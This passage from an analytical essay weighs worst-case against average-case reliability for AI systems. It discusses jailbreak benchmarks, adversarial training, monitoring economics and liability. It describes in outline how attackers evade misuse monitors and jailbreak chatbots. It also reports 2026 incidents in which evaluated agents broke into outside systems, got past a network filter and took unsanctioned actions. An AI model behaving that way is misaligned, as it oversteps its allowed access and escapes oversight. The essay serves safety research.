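The insurer's claims fall outside that range on the most natural reading of the example. If claims of $N million or more arrive every N^1.5 months, then k is 2.5, and the average is finite, at about $3 million a month. The company would lose money slowly. Claims above $25 million would account for only a fifth of the average, so preventing all the smaller ones would reduce the expected cost to about $0.6 million a month, well below revenue. For the average to be infinite, claims of $25 million or more would have to arrive about every two years instead of every ten.

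Whether fixing problems one by one works therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tail, and rare events provide little data for estimating it. A commenter on the post similarly argued that a power law observed for moderate losses cannot simply be extended to enormous ones.

Another commenter objected that an insurer's losses have a ceiling. If every insured building burned down, the bill might come to $10 billion, and by the example's formula that would happen about once in 83,000 years. Wentworth agreed that most real losses are bounded, but said the difficulty was the number of unrelated rare problems, each with significant but limited losses. His main exception was existential risk, where the size of a single event does matter.

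Someone else may also bear the extreme losses. Wentworth conceded that an insurer might leave the largest fires to the government, and Trout (2024) observes that governments have historically acted as insurers of last resort for uninsurable risks, none of them existential. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies. But moving a loss to the government doesn't prevent the harm, and no government could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it.

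Wentworth's more realistic example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact to cause a problem. He counted 100^6, or a trillion, places where something could go wrong. Counting each set of six once gives about 1.2 billion, still far too many to repair individually. A commenter answered that cars which are 99% safe per trip fail for simpler reasons, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. The commenter thought the many possible failures were unlikely, and that engineers could build a superhuman driver by fixing them one at a time. The reply was that cars with such simple faults have not yet reached the long tail of rare failures.

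One commenter pointed out that the big technology companies make a great deal of money while writing buggy programs and fixing them later. Wentworth agreed, but said that their programs are not highly reliable and do not have to be. If one bug in a hundred killed somebody, he wrote, lawsuits would have put the companies out of business years ago.

An average is a reasonable way to measure danger that comes from many moderate failures, provided that the tester weights each failure by the harm it causes. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a reason to take such failures seriously even when each is improbable. For example, a terrorist might join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data. This is unlikely, but there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 0.1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 10%.

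A commenter who had debated Wentworth before accepted that AI systems were quite likely to make blunders and that these might kill people, but thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by mistake or by random exploration. On this view, the risk comes almost entirely from an AI that is trying to cause one. Such an AI would have to generalise very well, because it would have no earlier existential catastrophe to learn from, so it should also cope with unusual cases.

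The commenter recognised that this argument has a gap, because an AI might generalise its abilities well but generalise badly from what people have told it to what they want. Wentworth thought this was roughly the right counterargument. Even an AI with unlimited data and computing power that could predict everything would still need someone to specify its goal, and he expected mistakes in the specification to appear in a vast number of corner cases. The commenter largely agreed, but took this to mean that nobody can be confident of a good outcome, which is a weaker claim than predicting a bad one.

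The exchange weakens premise 1 as a claim about rare random failures but leaves it stronger as a claim about malign ones. The commenter argues that a chatbot that fails once in a million requests through incompetence is a nuisance or a local tragedy, and that making such errors even rarer does little to prevent an existential catastrophe.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah is more optimistic about learning from failures. In *AN 80*, an issue of a newsletter on AI alignment, he says his main reason for optimism about AI safety is that people will see problems in advance. This helps only if the early problems are survivable and similar enough to the later ones that people learn something from fixing them. An AI that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm would not produce such early problems.

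### How many failures a harm requires

Some harms require a long series of failures. In a 2023 online debate about preventing the misuse of AI models, one participant imagined a biological attack by a small team without top expertise. The team would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which meant at least hundreds of answered queries and perhaps thousands.

Cybercrime works differently. Thousands of people already hack for a living and AI mainly makes their labour cheaper, so the harm grows with the volume of use. The participant suggested that answering fewer than 100,000 cybercrime queries might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. A model that answered 1,000 harmful queries could therefore be reliable enough to limit cybercrime but far too unreliable to prevent a biological attack.

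Even worst-case reliability does not require a model that never fails, if something else can stop the attacker. Suppose a company has enough staff to review one harmless query in 1,000, and its automatic monitors, set to flag that share, independently catch each weapons query with a probability of only 5%. If an attack takes 100 queries, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

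That result depends on how many queries the attack needs and how many attackers there are. If ten good answers were enough, the company would catch the attacker only 40% of the time. With 200 separate groups, each needing 100 queries, the chance that at least one gets through is about 70%. The participant proposed reacting to evidence, for example by shutting down the service or paying for more human review once there were more than three open criminal investigations.

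The calculation also assumes that the monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching an attacker at every query. An attacker who knew a wording that the monitors miss could use it every time. To prevent this, the plan keeps users from learning whether they have evaded the monitors until the company bans them.

The participant's main opponent in the debate replied that the monitors are themselves machine-learning models, and that published attacks on detection systems often succeed in 50% or even 100% of attempts. Reviewing everything by hand would be expensive, at $6.25 a month for each customer paying $20, assuming 300 queries a month, 15 seconds per query and wages of $5 an hour. At the time, nobody had publicly built or tested the full set of defences, so the 5% figure was an assumption.

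The two sides agreed that greater resistance to attack would make monitoring cheaper and more effective, but disagreed over whether companies needed models much more resistant than those of 2023. That depends on how many model responses a given attack requires and whether the company can remove an attacker partway through, neither of which is a property of the model alone.

### When average-case reliability is enough

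Average-case reliability is enough when people can reverse errors, developers retrain on new feedback faster than harm accumulates, or safeguards around the model stop a single failure from becoming a disaster.

Each of these depends on something that average performance doesn't measure. People can reverse only the errors they notice. Retraining corrects a model only for the situations that feedback covers, and according to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a misaligned AI would probably wait until its developers had connected it to the internet before misbehaving. Safeguards help less if they share the model's weaknesses.

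FAR AI described two ways to deal with exploitable helpers. Researchers could make them resistant to attack, or they could design alignment methods that work even when models are vulnerable. FAR AI was more excited by the second, "fault-tolerant" approach because few people were working on it and it seemed plausibly tractable, though it said the idea needed more development. Researchers had put great effort into resisting attacks, with modest progress. In 2023 FAR AI gave a 20% chance that they would solve that problem before transformative AI arrived, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would.

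FAR AI counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. This definition allowed for some exploitation. Attackers could permanently trick the systems into giving them 10% more resources in every trade. They could also divert most of an AI's resources for a time, as long as the effects were temporary and the attackers eventually ran out of tricks. An aligned main system that attackers could sometimes fool would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair itself. FAR AI was more worried about vulnerable helper systems, because a helper's errors can shape the aims of the system it trains.

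Businesses face a more ordinary version of the choice. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) advised most companies against building attack-resistant models in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, and supported the advice with a simple cost model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that attacks don't reduce the robust model's accuracy. If an attack costs no more than an ordinary error, the two models break even when z = Ap.

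If the standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, so it can give up less than one percentage point of accuracy. The calculation also ignores training, which Raff and colleagues estimate takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

Raff and colleagues' result changes a great deal when attacks cost more than ordinary errors. If an attack costs ten times as much, the robust model breaks even at an accuracy of 86%. If it costs 100 times as much, the model breaks even at 47%. They acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank may recover a loan it approved by mistake, since borrowers often repay voluntarily and courts can compel the rest. But a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

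Real robust models also fall short of the one in the cost model. In the photograph test by Robey and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 percentage points and raised it under attack by about 46. If all errors are equally harmful, the adversarially trained network is better only when more than about 18% of the images come from an attacker. If an error caused by an attack is 100 times as harmful, that threshold falls to about 0.2%. Attackers will probably never supply 18% of the images at a company that sorts holiday pictures, but they could easily supply more than 0.2% of the inputs to a bank's fraud detector.

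Raff and colleagues recommend looking for remedies outside the model first. For example, a company can make its training data harder to poison by verifying the data with cryptographic signatures. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one record, protects against attackers who try to extract private information. A model that only a company's own staff can use is a less likely target than one that evaluates strangers' transactions. Raff and colleagues accept that robust models can be necessary for companies that face realistic attacks and have no such remedies.

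Their method multiplies the probability of an attack by the loss it would cause, which is a form of average-case reasoning. It works well as long as somebody can estimate that loss. We cannot use it to decide whether to protect a system whose failure might be unrecoverable, because the answer then depends almost entirely on the number chosen for the loss from a catastrophe.

### Incidents with AI agents in 2026

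Premise 1 suggests that serious failures will be either rare or deliberately provoked. Several incidents in 2026 do not fit either description well.

In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs with safeguards off.

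In none of these accounts did an outside attacker supply a damaging input, and the failures were not rare under the conditions in which they occurred. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, which is more like exploiting a helper than making a random mistake.

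UK AISI saw the behaviour in 8% of runs. These were tests with the safeguards off, so the result gives no estimate of how often users would see such behaviour in deployment. It does show that a modest number of trials can reveal the behaviour under the right conditions.

Public incidents are also a biased sample, since people are more likely to notice and report large failures than subtle ones. Counting them does not show how many rare or provoked failures go unnoticed. But the public failures occurred when capable agents had tools and a score to pursue. Testers could have measured how often such failures happen by running more trials in the same conditions, without searching for a worst-case input.

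## Which kinds of robustness improve as models become more capable

Advocates of worst-case work argue that average-case robustness will improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers can leave it to others, but that worst-case reliability will not improve by itself. Researchers can test both claims by comparing scores across many models of different ability.

### A single score for capability

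Ren and colleagues made this check for a wide range of safety benchmarks. To get one number for each model's general ability, they started with the scores of 26 chat models, none newer than 2024, on twelve standard benchmarks in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not outweigh the rest.

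They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The capability scores are the entries of Bw, where B is the rescaled table and w is the list of weights, whose squares add up to 1. This one score per model captured 71% of the variation in the twelve columns, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

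Finally, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every safety score so that higher means safer, and they called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They repeated the calculation with training computation in place of capability for the 21 of 26 models where they could find or estimate it.

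For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the robustness results cover 63 adversarially trained networks.

| Test | Inputs | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that image models tend to get wrong | 97.9% | – |
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
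| AdvGLUE | Questions with typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompt templates that people wrote | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that an attacking model wrote | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks that a gradient search found | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | Photographs altered to fool the network under test | −41.8% | – |

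A jailbreak is a prompt intended to make a chatbot comply with a request that it is supposed to refuse.

The tests that correlate strongly with capability all began as adversarial tests, built by collecting inputs that fooled the models of the time and then fixing the set. Ren and colleagues suggest that ANLI and ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models, but that they now mostly track general performance. In AdvGLUE, the original questions correlate with capability at 61.7%, about as strongly as the adversarially altered ones, so the alterations add little. A worst-case test can therefore become an average-case test over time, because its inputs were chosen to fool older models.

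### What the correlations leave open

The jailbreak results are not worst-case measurements, so the table does not show that only average-case robustness improves with capability. Ren and colleagues took the jailbreaks from existing collections and did not search for the weakest point of each of the 26 models. A model that resists a fixed set of old prompts may still fail against an attacker who adapts to its refusals.

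The negative signs are also unreliable. With 26 models, a correlation must be at least about 39% in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the TAP correlation is, and barely. The true threshold is probably higher, because several of the models are different sizes of the same product and so are not independent. None of the three jailbreak correlations with training computation comes close to significance. The results show no sign that capability helped against these jailbreaks, but they don't establish that it hurt.

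The models may also differ in how heavily they were trained to refuse. If the weaker models received more of this training than the stronger ones, the correlation would be negative even if ability had no effect on robustness. A weak model can also look robust because it is incompetent. If a jailbreak gets a tiny model to write a computer virus and the result is gibberish, a grader looking for harmful content will record a failed attack.

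The image result has a different problem. All 63 networks were trained adversarially to make them more robust, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. A correlation of −41.8% is too large to be chance in a sample of that size, but it may mainly reflect how much accuracy each developer gave up for robustness. Networks without such training provide better evidence for premise 3. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) states that attackers who can read an undefended image network's parameters could generally break it completely, whatever its size.

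A rank correlation also ignores the size of improvements. The 97.9% correlation for ImageNet-A means that the more accurate network nearly always does better on hard photographs, but it could still do badly. A low correlation does not make a benchmark relevant to safety, since a test of whether a model prefers blue to green would probably have a low correlation too.

Ren and colleagues distrust verbal arguments such as the one about corner cases, so they want every new safety evaluation to report its correlation with capability. They also want developers to measure that correlation again when training methods change. By that standard, their own figures for 2024 chat models need checking against later models.

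### Natural changes in the data

Earlier evidence also suggests that average-case robustness rises with accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They tested whether a model does better on new kinds of photographs than its accuracy on the standard test would predict, which they called effective robustness. Most proposed robustness methods gave no such benefit on natural photographs. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, but much of the gap between accuracy on the standard test and on new photographs remained.

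In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on the original data strongly predicts accuracy on changed data across many models and kinds of change, and that plotting one against the other gives something close to a line. The exceptions included some artificial corruptions of small photographs and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, so a buyer of a medical scanner cannot assume that the pattern holds for it.

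A model can move up this line without becoming any more robust in the narrower sense. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on familiar photographs and from 65% to 79% on unfamiliar ones, users with unfamiliar photographs are better off, but the improvement may be just what the line predicts. The corruption test by Hendrycks and Dietterich included a measure that adjusted for general accuracy, and it showed negligible progress between network generations. Ren and colleagues report that later work shifted towards measures without this adjustment, which therefore rise more easily with general accuracy.

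### Model size and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) addresses several problems with comparing unrelated chatbots by comparing different sizes of the same model, running a new attack against each one, and counting an attack as successful only if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Most of the tests use the Pythia models, which range from about 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and share the same training data. The main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses a model's parameters to search for a short string of text that, when added to the prompt, is most likely to cause a wrong answer.

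Without any defensive training, the benefit of size depended on the task. When models judged whether a film review was positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another less than one-fiftieth its size. When models had to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. Ordinary accuracy in spam detection was 98% for the smallest model and 99% for the largest, so it gave almost no indication of how well an attack would work.

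Howe and colleagues then put the models through repeated rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

The larger models' new resistance also transferred better to an unfamiliar attack. After training against hostile text at the end of a prompt, they kept most of their protection when the text was placed 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably withstood hostile text at the start of the prompt.

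For a model of any given size, attackers had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large adversarially trained models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. They are extrapolating from fairly small models, mostly doing classification.

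Work on images also suggests that scale helps a great deal when networks are trained for robustness. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that scaled up both the network and its adversarial training. The best network, with about a billion parameters and 5 billion training examples, correctly classified 71% of ImageNet photographs when an attack could change each pixel by at most 4/255, more than ten percentage points better than previous efforts. It correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered photographs.

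Among small chatbots, greater size mainly increased the computation needed for attacks that were already compute-heavy. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. GCG, a compute-heavy attack, succeeded on 99% of harmful requests within ten steps against the smaller model and 73% against the larger one. Stock jailbreak templates, which need almost no computation, still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger model, down from 99%. The computation GCG needed for a 50% success rate grew twentyfold, but most of that increase came from running a model about 15 times larger.

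Schwinn and colleagues give a reason to discount even these modest gains. Attackers can change an image by tiny amounts, but a prompt is made of separate words, which makes gradient methods much weaker. Automated attacks on language models often fall well short of complete success even against undefended models, and human jailbreakers outperform them. Larger models may therefore seem more robust partly because the attacks fail to find prompts that would work.

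### Later stages of training

After chatbots learn to predict text, they go through several more kinds of training, each of which can change how well they resist attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues studied Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters and available copies from each training stage. The copies share the same size and starting point, so comparing them avoids some of the confusion of comparing models from different companies. The percentages show the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

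| Training completed | GCG | Rewording by a second model | Stock templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Plus example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Plus preferences between answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Plus rewards for answers a program can check | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after training on example answers, and the next two stages undid much of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few hostile prompts and that rewarding correct answers did little to preserve the model's refusals. Developers usually release the final version, which here was the easiest of the three chat versions to jailbreak with templates. A company that improves a chatbot this way could unintentionally make it less robust, and its ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the loss.

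Safety training also protected Qwen3-4B unevenly. The computation needed to break the safety-trained version varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment among the best protected and cybercrime among the worst. According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, this is probably because safety data contain many more examples of some harms than others. A higher average does not by itself protect a model against attackers interested in cybercrime.

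### More time to reason

Some newer models write out intermediate steps before answering, and users or developers can increase the computation spent on these steps. This reasoning improves ordinary answers, so companies have reasons to pursue it apart from security. If it also makes models harder to attack, premise 3 is partly wrong.

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested how reasoning time affects robustness in two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training on the tasks they studied. In one experiment, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker filled that space with worked examples in which, for instance, every answer was 42. The attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, however long the attacker's text was. Hidden instructions on web pages also stopped working in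 most settings once the model had enough time to reason.

More reasoning did not always help at first. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning made the attack more successful, because a model that reasoned very little could not follow the attacker's pattern.

Longer reasoning also improved a measure close to conditional value at risk. Zaremba and colleagues tried 35 known jailbreaks on each of 60 harmful requests and averaged the scores of the worst 10% of the responses. This average improved almost steadily with reasoning time, so the gain extended beyond typical prompts.

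Zaremba and colleagues found that more reasoning helped much less when a second model could rewrite harmful requests for up to 25 attempts. The attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of reasoning, often by removing the harmful purpose from the request, for example by asking for a general comparison of privacy tools. They attribute the result to a mismatch between the grader and the model's policies, since a helpful answer to the reworded question may not break any rule. More reasoning can help a model apply clear rules, but it cannot resolve ambiguity in the rules themselves.

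Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. When Zaremba and colleagues tried successful prompts on the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest and 19% at the highest. The testers still found 20 working prompts at every level. Doubling the number of attempts needed helps a company that can ban users after repeated attempts, but it helps less if attackers can buy new accounts cheaply.

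Later work found limits to the robustness gained from extra reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the benefit in smaller open models, but found that more reasoning made them consistently less robust when attackers could read the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, because its training has brought hostile inputs closer to what it can handle. If so, reasoning can add to earlier defensive work but not replace it. Zaremba and colleagues themselves found that a prompt can make a model reason less, which makes it more vulnerable again.

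### Evidence from leading models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) drew on a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable overall, as were newer ones, but both relationships were too inconsistent between individual models to rely on. Turning on reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference for o3-mini. These results contrast with the near-zero attack success rates in OpenAI's arithmetic and web-page experiments. The competition is the better guide to how models would fare against a determined attacker, because its participants could invent attacks and respond to failures.

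Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk based on his team's tests with most of the leading AI companies, also reported a weak positive trend. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations of similar size. The sign changed with different models and attacks, as one would expect if capability has little direct effect on resistance.

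The large gains that Davies described, in one case about fortyfold, came from companies that had invested specifically in defences. Some added separate classifiers to flag harmful exchanges, and others used extra training for robustness. Computer Weekly reported that testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way around earlier models' safety rules, and several hours for later ones. Comparing models only by release date would wrongly attribute this improvement to the general progress of AI.

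*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found that robustness to automated jailbreaks does not improve steadily from one version of a frontier model to the next, although the attacking model also changed between rounds of testing.

### Which improvements would happen anyway

Some kinds of robustness may improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them. The evidence supports this for average accuracy on naturally hard photographs, under many natural changes in the data, and on adversarial questions written for older models. A safety researcher who raises one of these scores is probably making a gain that would have come with the next generation of models anyway.

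However, this evidence comes from averages and from tests where models fail often enough to be compared. A benchmark of a few thousand questions cannot show whether failures on ordinary inputs become as rare as one in a million. The correlations therefore don't show whether greater capability will also remove tail failures, which are among the sources of catastrophe in premise 1.

Greater capability does not reliably make a model more resistant to an attacker who adapts to it. Undefended image networks failed under attack at every size, and in language models the effect of size varied with the task and the attack. General progress can still help. Longer reasoning made several kinds of attack less successful without any defensive training, and larger models learned more from each adversarial example. The same defences may therefore work better on future models, so researchers have some reason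 to test whether a method improves with scale before judging it by its results on a small model.

Worst-case reliability could also improve because companies would pay for it without prompting from safety researchers. The largest gains that Davies reported came from company investment. Whether those gains count as extra safety progress depends on why the companies invested, which a correlation with capability does not show.

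## What companies are rewarded for making reliable

Premise 2 is that customers reward average-case robustness, so companies would pursue it regardless of what safety researchers do. The correlations with capability do not test this claim, because a property can be profitable without making a model more capable. For example, a filter that stops a bank's chatbot from revealing other customers' balances makes the chatbot easier to sell without improving the model's reasoning.

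### Commercial value and general capability

In an online exchange in the months after ChatGPT's release, two people disagreed about this distinction, using robustness as an example. One wanted safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, the gains in general ability that come with a safety method. The other, who had done early work on training models from human feedback, thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work with such side effects.

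The stricter participant took general capabilities to mean broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency. In image recognition, the main measure is accuracy on ImageNet, because it predicts performance on many other tasks. Making a network adversarially robust lowers that accuracy and improves only its scores under attack. The participant wrote that if adversarial robustness became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, many researchers from the wider field would start working on it, and safety researchers should then work on other things.

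The human-feedback researcher objected that unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications, so any method that makes practical systems more robust also makes products more valuable. For instance, chatbots' tendency to state falsehoods confidently was a major obstacle to a company like Google releasing one. The stricter participant agreed about the commercial value but did not count it as general capability. Systems that people consider safe reach the market sooner, which could bring dangerous AI closer, but the participant thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working directly on capabilities.

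The test of whether the field would rush into a research area therefore identifies only one reason for companies to take it over. Companies will also pay for work that lowers accuracy if customers want the result. For example, a bank might want a slightly less accurate fraud detector that fraudsters cannot fool. A safety researcher who wants to avoid duplicating company work has to ask whether the work raises general ability and who would pay for it.

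The two also disagreed about how to weigh side effects. The stricter participant ultimately wanted a high ratio of safety gains to capability gains, but recommended aiming for minimal side effects as a working rule, because competition and motivated reasoning would lead researchers to excuse too much. The human-feedback researcher preferred to score a project as its safety gain minus X times the amount it speeds up AI development. Suppose one project yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another takes the same labour and yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. The first has the better ratio, but the second scores higher by subtraction whenever X is below 9.

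The human-feedback researcher roughly guessed that the speed-up would probably be less than 1% if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities. The stricter participant countered that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had brought ChatGPT forward and set off a race for investment. The human-feedback researcher blamed the publicity around ChatGPT's release. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot long before and kept it for research, even though it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money.

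Some adversarial work was never neglected. Dan H, a commenter on an effective altruism forum, pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere were already collecting text that fools models when Redwood Research began a similar project. This existing work included ANLI, the set of adversarial questions on which scores now closely follow general ability. Dan H had not seen evidence that such work could be done without making models much more capable.

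### Reliability thresholds

Customers often pay for reliability far beyond good typical behaviour. In the discussion below *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, the commenter who had debated Wentworth before proposed that many products are worth little until failures become rarer than some threshold, after which their value rises quickly. A self-driving car that needs human help to avoid an accident on one trip in 100 still needs a driver on every trip, so it saves almost no labour. Programmers avoid building on a component that keeps failing, because they would have to plan around its failures. The commenter would not use Google Docs if it had a 0.1% chance of failing to save a document.

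For illustration, the commenter supposed that a product failing 0.1% of the time might win 1% of its potential market, one failing 0.01% of the time 50%, and one failing 0.001% of the time 99%. If the whole market is worth $10 billion a year, each tenfold reduction in failures brings in another $4.9 billion a year. Any further improvement can add at most $100 million a year. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to pursue several nines of reliability, but only a weak one to continue past the point where customers stop noticing.

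These are failure rates in ordinary use, so the threshold view supports a stronger form of premise 2, that markets pay for very high average-case reliability. They do not necessarily pay for resistance to attack. A car that would crash if someone put a particular sticker on a road sign can still meet its buyers' threshold as long as nobody does so.

Companies can also sell a less reliable product if a person stays in charge. Wentworth gave the examples of cruise control and automatic emergency braking. These have economic value without solving the rare problems, although far less value than a car that would free workers from driving to work.

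Some companies spend money on worst-case reliability when a single failure could ruin them. Wentworth was an intern at the largest high-frequency trader in US options when Knight Capital collapsed. His firm tested its software more thoroughly than any other he had worked for, and everybody there knew that one bug could end the company. He believes engineers almost never achieve high reliability just by fixing bugs as they appear. They also use formal specifications, proofs of correctness and tests designed to break the program.

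### Liability

The options trader would have lost its own money. When the losses fall on other people, a company has the same reason to be careful only if the law makes it pay. One reader of Wentworth's post worried that the rare events that determine a technology's economic value may not be the ones that make it risky. Wentworth replied that once people know an area has serious rare risks, they tend to introduce regulation or liability, which makes someone who could have prevented the harm pay for it. But this fails when nobody knows about the risk, or when liability law is bad. His post also mentions bankruptcy, which limits what a company can lose.

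A simple model shows how much that limit can matter. Suppose an AI product starts with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and each extra nine of reliability costs its developer $50 million. The disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, but the company can lose at most $100 billion because that is all it is worth. Each extra nine cuts the probability from p to p/10, which reduces the expected loss by 0.9 × p × L, where L is the loss the decision-maker takes into account.

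| Chance of disaster | Average saving for the company | Average saving for society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | $9 billion | $900 billion |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | $900 million | $90 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $90 million | $9 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | $9 million | $900 million |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.9 million | $90 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | $0.09 million | $9 million |

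The company stops at 1 in 10,000, because the next nine would cost $50 million and save it only $9 million. Society would want it to continue to 1 in 1,000,000, because those two additional nines would cost $100 million and reduce the expected harm by $990 million.

If every nine costs the same, the gap is log₁₀(H/L) nines, where H is the true harm and L is the most the company can lose. The cost per nine does not affect the gap. At $500 million each, the company and society would both stop one nine earlier, so the gap would stay the same. But if each nine costs ten times as much as the one before, the company stops at 1 in 1,000 and society at 1 in 10,000, a gap of one nine.

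A company worth $1 trillion would stop at 1 in 100,000, while society wants 1 in 1 million. But victims may struggle to prove which company's model contributed to a disaster. If the $100 billion company expects to pay in only one case in ten, it stops at 1 in 1,000.

Ignorance of the risk has an even larger effect. If the company wrongly believes that the chance of disaster is one in a million, the next nine appears to save it only $90,000, so it spends nothing and the 10% risk remains.

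The model also assumes that spending improves reliability immediately. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, from January 2025, accepts that people will spend more on safety as they give AI more important work, but argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly to rely on. Commercial aviation has reached about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, slightly better than seven nines. Everyone involved had a strong interest in safe flights, yet fatalities per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, or two nines. AI developers will probably have much less time. They also have no single outcome to count that is comparable to whether a plane landed safely.

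### Company research before 2025

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examines how far companies' incentives extend to safety research. It sorts 80 papers on safe AI development, published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, into one category each. Robustness had 10 papers, or 13%. Only human feedback, with 31, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, with 19, had more.

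Delaney and colleagues define robustness as better worst-case performance, even on anomalous inputs. This category covers both unfamiliar situations and deliberate attacks, so the count doesn't show how much of the work went to each. The count may also be too low, because publishing defences helps attackers, which gives companies a reason not to publish them.

Delaney and colleagues then asked what companies could gain from each type of research. Robustness protects a company's reputation. Microsoft's reputation suffered when an early version of its Bing chatbot adopted a persona called Sydney and threatened users. Regulators may demand strong evidence of reliability for surgical robots and driverless cars. Companies can also sell more robust systems for higher-stakes uses, which Delaney and colleagues thought would often justify some loss of peak performance. They did not list robustness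 among the areas companies were likely to neglect, so the further premise that companies will do too little about the worst case was already doubtful for robustness in general.

### Losses to customers and losses to strangers

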